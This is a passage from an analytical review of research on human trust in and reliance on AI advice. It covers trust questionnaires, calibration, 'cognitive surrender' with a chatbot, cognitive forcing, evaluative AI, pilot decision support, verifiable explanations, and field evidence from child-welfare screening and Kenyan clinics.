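It is also unclear what trust questionnaires measure, but more researchers have compared people's answers with their behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item trust scale with current AI systems and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers altered how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Neither result shows whether people's trust is justified or whether they act on it.

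### Calibration overall and case by case

Evaluators can't easily tell from a trust scale whether someone's trust is calibrated, because a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Evaluators can instead ask people how many answers out of 100 they think the AI gets right. Someone who says 90 when the AI gets 80 right overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points.

People can estimate the AI's accuracy exactly and still follow the wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. For each answer, a user says how likely it is to be right, then accepts or rejects it:

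| Her rating of the answer | Answers | AI right | Her response | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 6 | Accepts | 6 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Rejects | 0 |
| **Average 80%** | **10** | **8** | | **6** |

Her ratings average 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy, and she accepts 80% of its answers. But she accepts both wrong answers and rejects two right ones, so she scores six, two fewer than if she had accepted everything. To find the problem, an evaluator has to compare her ratings with the AI's accuracy at each rating level. The AI was right on 75% of the answers she rated at 90% and on all of those she rated at 40%. With only ten questions, this could be bad luck, so an evaluator would need many more.

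The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues had a similar result. The AI was right about half of the claims, and participants used its verdict at a similar rate (55%), but they accepted many of its wrong verdicts and did not use many of its right ones, as the previous section showed.

Trust can also change during a session, so some researchers measure it repeatedly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes asking people after each problem how much they trust the AI, then checking whether they switch to its answer the next time they disagree with it. It notes that a general tendency to trust, a personality trait, did not predict reliance in earlier research.

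Researchers can assess confidence in the same way, by comparing how sure people are of their answers with how often they are right. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded confidence in one of their experiments on film details. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% right. Those who could consult the AI, which was usually wrong, had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right. If we read the ratings as percentages, confidence was close to accuracy without the AI and far above it with the AI.

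Asking participants to rate their confidence may have changed their behaviour. Unpaid participants without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions in this experiment, but 32% in the next one, which left out the ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have encouraged people to guess.

### Trust ratings in real and proxy tasks

Evaluators often use trust ratings to choose between designs. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed early on that this can lead to the wrong choice. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given percentage of a meal's nutrients. It was correct for 75% of the 24 meals. They tested two kinds of explanation, one that showed four similar meals as examples and one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

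In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about meals. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task, in place of the real decision, to test whether people understand an AI. In another experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, which showed each person examples for half of the meals and ingredients for the other half.

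| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it explained them with examples, while people who judged the meals trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Most of the people who judged the meals also preferred the ingredients and found them more helpful, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

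Participants agreed more often with the version of the AI they trusted more. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the table implies that they agreed with the AI on about 74% of meals when they saw ingredients and 68% when they saw examples. The extra agreement was mostly with wrong recommendations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more thought, so people who judged the meals skipped them and accepted the recommendation. People who predicted the AI's decisions couldn't skip the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. But this is still a guess, because none of the measures recorded what participants read.

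Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the proxy task had. The researchers suggest that talking made people study the explanations more closely, which fits the earlier evidence that thinking aloud can change decisions. However, these 11 were mostly graduate students, unlike the online workers in the main experiments, and no similar group worked silently.

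Explanations can also raise trust by hiding a system's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

### Stated trust and the use of advice

Warren and colleagues tested whether individuals who report more trust also follow more advice, which a comparison of two designs doesn't show. They gave their 208 participants a trust questionnaire after the last claim. Trust had a moderate correlation of .425 with how often people used the AI's verdict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use.

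Participants who trusted the AI more also said more often that they had based their decisions on its explanations (a correlation of .26) and less often that they had based them on the evidence (−.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are between self-reports, because participants ticked boxes to say what they had used. Such answers hardly differed between groups that had opened very different numbers of documents, as the previous section described.

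In the PhD thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the same experiment, Sun (2026) reports the same correlations but interprets the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". This is reasonable because the questionnaire covers people's intentions as well as their beliefs about the AI. It also makes the correlation of .425 less impressive, because we would expect people's accounts of their own reliance to match their behaviour more closely than a general attitude would. Most of the variation remains unexplained.

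The correlation between trust and using the AI's verdict was positive overall but negative within each of the three explanation groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35), and neither Warren and colleagues nor Sun explains why. This could happen only if the groups with higher average trust also used the verdict much more, but the groups did not clearly differ in trust or use. A sign error seems likely, but even with the signs reversed, the overall correlation should be nearer to .3 than the reported value. The participants' comments support a link between trusting the AI more and using it more, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

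Other research also finds that trust only partly explains reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance, and the effect was small. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which used interviews and think-aloud sessions, students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. The paper attributes this partly to social barriers to asking a person. A university that measured only trust might wrongly conclude that its students seldom used AI.

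### Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people often adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They call this cognitive surrender and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep reasoning, as when they use a calculator. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, including a small extra online sample for the first experiment.

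Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think at first that it costs ten.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

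| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Puzzles on which people opened the chat | | 54% | 53% |
| Advice followed after opening the chat | | 93% | 80% |

People who used the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who had no AI when the chatbot was right, and about 14 points less accurate when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract).

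The chatbot also raised people's confidence. At the end, people who had access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so accuracy with it was about 51%, only five points higher than without it. Both groups were more confident than accurate, by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. People who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

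The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this limit, those who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Those who used it at most once did about equally well in both cases.

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. They were slightly more confident when the chatbot was available (82% against 78%), and equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since the odds of a right answer rose by 22% with every ten points of confidence.

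Shaw and Nave also found that trust predicted who followed wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, which would raise a 50% chance to 78%. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just used it, rather than used it because they trusted it.

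### Whether participants stopped thinking

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon". They clearly show that people's accuracy depends on how accurate the chatbot is, but it is less clear that people accepted its answers without thinking.

Shaw and Nave observed whether people opened the chat and what they finally answered, and inferred the lack of scrutiny from this. When someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted the case as surrender if the person gave that answer (73% of such cases across the experiments) and as offloading if the person gave the right one (20%). In the remaining 7%, the person gave a different wrong answer. This rule also counts participants as surrendering if they carefully worked through the chatbot's explanation and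 found it convincing.

The rule also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tend to come to mind first, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, it caused an error in about 27 of every 100 cases where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They followed its wrong answer in 80 of every 100, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases that count as surrender, the person would probably have been wrong anyway. They may still have accepted the answer without thinking, but the experiment did not record a first answer that might help to show this.

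The third experiment provides better evidence that participants scrutinised the chatbot's answers too little. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. After opening the chat, they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were not simply warier of it. This suggests that many of the others could have caught more errors if they had looked harder. The participants who got payments also got feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more.

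Chat transcripts and the time people spent on each puzzle would be more direct evidence. A participant who asked the chatbot to justify a step was presumably still thinking, even if the final answer was wrong. As with the film questions, a participant who did stop thinking was not necessarily foolish, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that performs better can be the best choice.

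### Choosing an adviser by its decisions or its reasons

Personal dilemmas often have no agreed right answer, so evaluators can't compare people's trust in advice about them with the advice's accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) instead studied which of three AI advisers people would choose. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with a reply from each adviser. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

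Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to work out which option each participant's values favoured. For someone who put caring about others above achievement, this was the party. The advisers then replied along these lines:

| What the adviser shared with the participant | Reply about the party | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
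| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

When two advisers recommended the same decision, participants chose the one that shared their reasons hardly more often than the one that didn't (31% against 29%). They favoured an adviser that used participants' own values to argue for the other option. Perhaps they wanted to hear the best case against what they were inclined to do, although Park and colleagues did not test whether anyone reconsidered. The study had no adviser that differed from participants on both the decision and the reasons, so participants might have found disagreement alone just as attractive.

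Participants also never said what they would have done. Someone who cares about her friends might still stay at home before an important presentation, in which case the "reasons only" adviser would have shared her decision as well as her reasons.

People's preferences changed when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. The adviser that shared only their reasons lost its lead, and no other adviser was clearly ahead. Participants could also now refuse all three. They refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks were different, but the 12% and 38% figures come from the same six tasks, so people were clearly more willing to ask an AI for advice than to let it act.

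All of these choices were hypothetical, and people might delegate more or less when the task is real. Still, someone who says she trusts an AI may mean only that she would like to hear its opinion, so evaluators should ask what she would trust it to do.

### What ratings are useful for

Trust ratings are easy to collect from everyone who uses a system. If a hospital tries out an AI system before buying it, the ratings can help predict which doctors will use it, but they are much less helpful for predicting who will use it well. A doctor who has tested the system on her own past cases may give it the same high score as a colleague who has never questioned it.

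Ratings also help find misunderstandings, particularly if the hospital asks doctors to estimate the AI's accuracy. If a doctor thinks the AI is right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, the hospital can correct him by showing him the AI's record. Asking him how likely each diagnosis is to be right would also show whether he has any sense of which ones the AI gets wrong.

Trust and confidence ratings cannot replace a record of what doctors check or how they respond to wrong advice. In the spacecraft experiments, participants' trust dropped after an early failure and slowly recovered, while their checking hardly changed. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors catch errors would learn more from giving them a few practice cases with wrong advice than from asking them all how much they trust the system.

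## Experiments that change how people decide

In one of the spacecraft experiments, the people who caught the false diagnosis had checked more, but perhaps only because they understood the system better. Checking takes time, so a hospital that wants its doctors to check more needs to know whether the checking itself helps. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to different ways of deciding, then measuring what they do and how well they decide.

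### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and its replacement, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

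In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to answer alone first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
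| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The table implies that when the AI was right, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% when the advice appeared immediately. This loss was smaller than the gain on meals where the AI was wrong, but the AI was right on three times as many meals. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, a drop too small to be clear.

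Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, and one of the designs adds half a minute to every decision. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, the share of decisions they got entirely right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. Both groups improved by similar amounts when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

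Buçinca and colleagues did not record whether participants studied the explanations, so the results don't show that people thought harder about the advice. Someone who has already answered may simply prefer their own answer. Answering first also doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first followed more wrong advice than people who saw the advice from the start.

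### Learning as a sign of engagement

People who think about an explanation should learn something from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used this idea to test whether people think about an AI's explanations. Their participants judged which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, was the key to three questions. Participants answered one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. Learning was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

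learning = (accuracy afterwards − accuracy before) ÷ (1 − accuracy before)

Someone who goes from 50% right to 75% scores 0.5. If accuracy fell, the researchers divided the drop by the accuracy before. They calculated the immediate benefit of the help in the same way, using the question that people answered with help. For comparison, each participant also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether they were right.

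| What the AI showed | People | Immediate benefit | Learning with AI | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Both, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved decisions, but people learned more than they did without AI only in the third design, which showed them an explanation and left them to work out the answer. A replication of the third experiment, with at least 270 new participants, had the same result. The AI explained each fact the same way in all three designs, so people probably processed the explanation more deeply when no recommendation came with it. Green arrows on the screen may also have helped, because they pointed to the explanation in the third design and to the recommended answer in the other two.

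Answering first, one of the three forms of cognitive forcing, produced no extra learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce over-reliance by making people reflect on what they already know, without making them combine that knowledge with the AI's information.

Learning is harder to fake than a click, but people can think carefully about advice without learning anything new. A doctor who compares the advice with what she already knows and rejects it has still engaged with it. Measuring learning also requires questions before and after the help, and the experiment tested only what people remembered a few minutes later. Because the AI was always right, the experiment could not show whether people who engaged more would catch more errors.

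### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In 2023, Miller proposed that AI systems stop recommending decisions and instead help people weigh the options, an approach called evaluative AI. For a patient with unclear symptoms, the software might list the two most likely diseases and offer evidence for and against each. The doctor would decide which evidence to look at and draw her own conclusion.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this proposal with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's own estimate. A third group could click one button to see which facts were evidence for a high income, according to the AI, and another to see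 which were evidence against it. Two more groups saw this evidence automatically, one with the AI's estimate and one without.

Letting people request evidence did not improve their estimates. The average squared error was 0.230 when people could request evidence, 0.200 without AI and 0.173 with the AI's estimate alone. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences between the three conditions could be due to chance, particularly as each person made only four estimates. People took about 52 seconds per estimate when they could request evidence, compared with 41 when they saw only the AI's estimate.

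Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened both sides every time. Most people who opened both sides did so within a few seconds of each other, which is hardly enough time to consider one before opening the other. They may still have read both afterwards, since the clicks don't show how long anyone spent reading.

The AI could add little, because its error of 0.178 was not much lower than that of people working alone. Kornowicz describes another 2024 test of Miller's proposal, by Le and colleagues, in which people classified house prices. Showing evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions and took no extra time. Some of the evidence was visible from the start, which may have affected the result. The income question also had only two possible answers, so it did not test the choice among several diagnoses that Miller had in mind.

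### Helping pilots before an emergency

AI can also help with the steps that lead up to a decision, an approach researchers call process-oriented support. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack and after their destination airport closed.

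Four groups of eight pilots used different versions of a tablet app that listed nearby airports. The basic version had no AI. Another recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. A third, which the researchers call continuous support, highlighted possible problems at the airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but didn't recommend any airports. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations.

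The pilots thought aloud, and their comments showed that the versions affected how they reasoned. After the heart attack, pilots who had only recommendations tended to start from the AI's top choice and look for reasons against it. Those with continuous support had often prepared a plan before anything went wrong, and if they also got a recommendation, they used it to confirm the plan. Their choices alone would not have shown this, because 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only recommendations, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

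The airport closure tested over-reliance. The AI recommended Hanover without accounting for the other flights that would divert there. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six who had recommendations, four who had continuous support and three who had both. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant.

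Zhang and Reicherts later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) that continuous support had led to less over-reliance than recommendations had. But with groups this small, a gap of six to four in the expected direction would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Continuous support also introduced its own bias, because the app marked slightly wet runways in red and some pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

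Of the pilots who had only recommendations, two thought of the traffic at Hanover, and both had set the AI's suggestions aside to think for themselves. This is the best clue that reasoning affected the result. But these two may have been more experienced or more sceptical to begin with, so a larger experiment would have to randomly assign some pilots to make a plan before they see the recommendations.

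Zhang and Reicherts also describe an experiment that applied process-oriented support to a language model. Participants chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One version of the AI recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on them. With the second version, people built slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. Diversification is a more useful measure here than profit because it does not depend on what the market does next. But writing out a plan took effort, and the version that recommended funds gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which version they preferred.

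### Changing the order of judgement

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining doctors' judgements with an AI's in four medical tasks. The table shows how often the final diagnosis was right.

| | Knee MRI | Heart tracing (ECG) | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Own answer first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
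| Second person breaks ties, no advice shown | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The third row is a simulation of the tiebreak procedure described earlier, using diagnoses that people had made separately.

In both tasks that tested the order of advice, people were more accurate when they saw the advice from the start. We would expect the opposite if answering first made people use advice better. Cabitza and colleagues state that every way of combining people with AI beat either alone, but the table shows that people who answered first were less accurate than the AI in three of the four tasks.

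The size of the effect is uncertain. In the ECG study, the researchers randomly divided 44 medical professionals into two groups. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so accepting more of its advice would have raised their scores, but accepting all of it would have given a score of 70%. The group that saw the advice from the start scored 82%, so its members either used the advice selectively or were already better at reading ECGs. The researchers couldn't rule out the second explanation because they had no unaided diagnoses from that group. In the MRI study, the same radiologists worked under both conditions but apparently on different scans, and one set may have been easier.

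Answering first also takes two judgements per case. None of these studies measured what the doctors looked at or how they reasoned, so the results can help a hospital choose a procedure but don't explain why one works better.

### Making the advice cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Explaining how the AI reached its answer is not enough, because it can reach a wrong answer through plausible reasoning or a right one through bad reasoning.

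They support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and people and the AI did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people and the AI achieved complementary performance. In the other three, they also achieved it, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence.

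The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see how each experiment had turned out. The type of task could also explain much of the pattern. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions that the right evidence can settle, while many of the failures involved predictions that nobody can verify when making the decision, such as whether a defendant would be re-arrested.

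A maze illustrates the argument. Suppose an AI draws a path through a maze to show that it can be solved. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one only requires following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. If solving a maze takes a minute, checking a path takes five seconds, and 20 of the AI's 100 paths cross a wall, someone who ignores the AI needs 100 minutes to solve all 100 mazes. Someone who checks every path and solves only the 20 mazes with faulty paths needs about 28 minutes and can be just as accurate. Fok and Weld cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people who saw such paths achieved complementary performance.

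A drawn path can prove that a maze has a solution, but a faulty path doesn't prove that it has none. If the AI says that a maze has no solution, the person still has to search for one.

Fok and Weld also imagine a harder question, in which a maze has three exits and the person has to find the nearest. They predict that drawing the path to one exit would not help enough, because it shows nothing about the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test either prediction, and their own account gives reason to doubt the second. A person can see that the three paths are open and compare their lengths, but cannot tell whether a shorter path exists without searching for one. If people still did better with all three paths, partial checking would have to be enough, which Fok and Weld allow for by describing verification as a matter of degree.

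Making AI advice easy to check doesn't help people who don't check it. In the cognitive forcing experiment, the screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and all the AI's errors came from missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have found these errors by comparing the list with the picture. Yet when the advice appeared immediately, they picked the right ingredient for only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong, compared with 49% for people without AI.

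### Explanations that also raise trust

An explanation may help people judge advice and also make them trust it more. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested for both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026). They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, its advice led each person to give up one right answer and correct 0.6 wrong ones.

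After the last car, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the result. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divided the link between perceived clarity and giving up right answers into three parts:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

The negative number means that people who found the AI's reasoning clearer gave up fewer right answers when compared with people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with giving up more right answers. These two associations outweighed the first, so overall, people who found the reasoning clearer tended to give up more right answers.

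Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so the model doesn't establish that trust or a sense of shared responsibility caused the errors. As in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants gave their ratings last, so the ratings may be a result of following the AI. The explanations had at most a small effect. The correlation between seeing them and giving up right answers was .105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people. To test the role of responsibility, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they will have to defend their decisions.

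### Whether the process causes the result

An experiment can change the process, the quality of decisions, both or neither, and there are examples of each:

| | Decisions clearly better | Decisions not clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| **Process measure improved** | Explanation without a recommendation (Gajos and Mamykina): more learning, more right answers | Card listing signs to look for on an X-ray (Han and colleagues): more looking back and forth between advice and image, no clear gain in diagnosis |
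| **Process measure did not improve** | Recommendation with an explanation (Gajos and Mamykina): no extra learning, more right answers | Evidence on request (Kornowicz): no more facts mentioned in people's accounts than with a plain recommendation, no better estimates |

Even when the decision process and the result both improve, the process may not have caused the result. If an AI is always right, people can do as well by copying it as by thinking. In the nutrition experiments, the explanations contained the fact people needed to answer the question. A person who read "avocados are a significant source of fat" could pick the meal with avocado whether or not they thought about it long enough to remember it. All three designs also helped people by similar amounts while they had the help, although learning differed widely.

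A better test would repeat these experiments with an AI that is sometimes wrong. If engagement helps people catch errors, people who see only explanations should catch more than people who also see a recommendation. But they might catch fewer, because a false explanation could mislead someone who takes it seriously. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that nobody knew how well their design would work when the AI made errors.

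Researchers could also increase checking in several ways, such as by making it quicker, paying for it or requiring it. Any one of these might affect decisions for another reason. A display that makes checking quicker may also be easier to understand, and a payment may make people try harder at everything. If every method that increased checking also led people to catch more errors, there would be much stronger evidence that checking was the cause.

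If checking increases but decisions don't improve, the extra checking may have been useless, or the AI may have made too few errors for it to matter. People may also have done what the researchers measured without thinking any harder.

### When a process measure becomes a target

People can meet a target for checking an AI's advice without thinking about the advice, especially once their employer starts to reward checking. Suppose 40 of a hospital's 100 doctors open the scan before accepting the AI's diagnosis because they want to check it. Opening the scan is then a good sign of care. If the hospital makes it compulsory, all 100 will open the scan, but the other 60 may close it without looking. In that case, the share of doctors who open the scan would rise from 40% to 100%, but they would catch no more errors than before.

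The 57 people in the income experiment who opened all the evidence would have fully met such a target, even though many of them opened both sides almost at once. In the spacecraft experiments, some people opened every necessary reading and still could not say what the readings showed.

Other requirements have the same weakness. If doctors have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a doctor in a hurry can enter anything and change it afterwards. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking people to justify changing their answer to match the AI's. This might make them think the first few times, but someone who has to do it 50 times a day can paste in the same sentence.

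The practice cases suggested earlier, in which the AI gives wrong advice, are harder to pass without thinking, because opening the scan is not enough. The hospital has to vary the errors and include cases where the AI is right. Otherwise, doctors will learn to spot the practice cases, or to reject advice whenever they suspect a test.

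## Evidence from workplaces that use decision support

An organisation that uses decision support already has records of how its staff respond to it. These records cover real decisions, and staff often know things about a case that an experimenter could not put on a screen. But the organisation keeps the records to run a service, and each record can be explained in more than one way.

| Record | What it may show | What else could explain it |
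|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often staff reject the AI's advice | The advice arrived after staff had already acted |
| Time between advice and decision | How long staff considered the advice | Interruptions or slow software |
| Records opened | What staff could have checked | Staff opened a page without reading it |
| Written reasons | Why someone rejected the advice | Staff pasted in a reason from an earlier case |
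| Later corrections | Which errors came to light | Few corrections may mean few errors or little follow-up |

The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that staff reject. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and reject 50 of them, an override rate of 5%. In the first, the AI is wrong 50 times. The doctors reject 45 wrong recommendations and five right ones, so they end up with ten errors. In the second, the AI is wrong 200 times, and the doctors reject recommendations more or less at random. They reject ten wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, so they end up with 230 errors.

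A hospital can tell which of the two it resembles by asking specialists to re-examine a random sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 100, they would expect about 20 errors at the second hospital and probably one or none at the first. A good audit result, like a high accuracy score, doesn't show that the doctors check the recommendations.

### A faulty child-welfare score

Staff and managers seldom know at the time which recommendations are wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers identify some of them afterwards. Call workers at the county's child abuse hotline decide whether to have a family investigated. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, described earlier, shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's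 approval.

For a time, the software wrongly read some entries in families' records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 hotline reports from before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they changed which reports they chose. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory.

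The workers did not follow it blindly, however. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled that way by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When a score was too high, the workers' decisions clearly differed from those on other reports only in the highest range.

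Staff rejected a third of the mandatory labels, and some of those rejections compensated for a fault that nobody had yet found. A manager who looked only at the override rate might have told staff to comply with the labels.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves and had learned the job before the tool existed. But the data don't show whether workers noticed that a score looked wrong. A worker who decided from the call and the records and gave the score little thought would also have investigated more of the families whose risk the score understated.

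The fault may still have done harm. Researchers cannot recreate it for reports made before the tool was introduced, so they don't know what share of the wrongly labelled families the workers would have investigated without the label. The 57% could be well above that share. It could also be close to it, because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

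More recent field studies have included a comparison group. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow mark meant moderate concern. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could leave the decision unchanged.

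Clinicians entered a decision before the AI commented on it, so the log recorded their first answer, as in a two-step task. The software also ran for the other half of the clinicians but hid its alerts from them, so Korom and colleagues could compare how often each group ended a visit with a red alert still active. They call this the "left in red" rate.

At first, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

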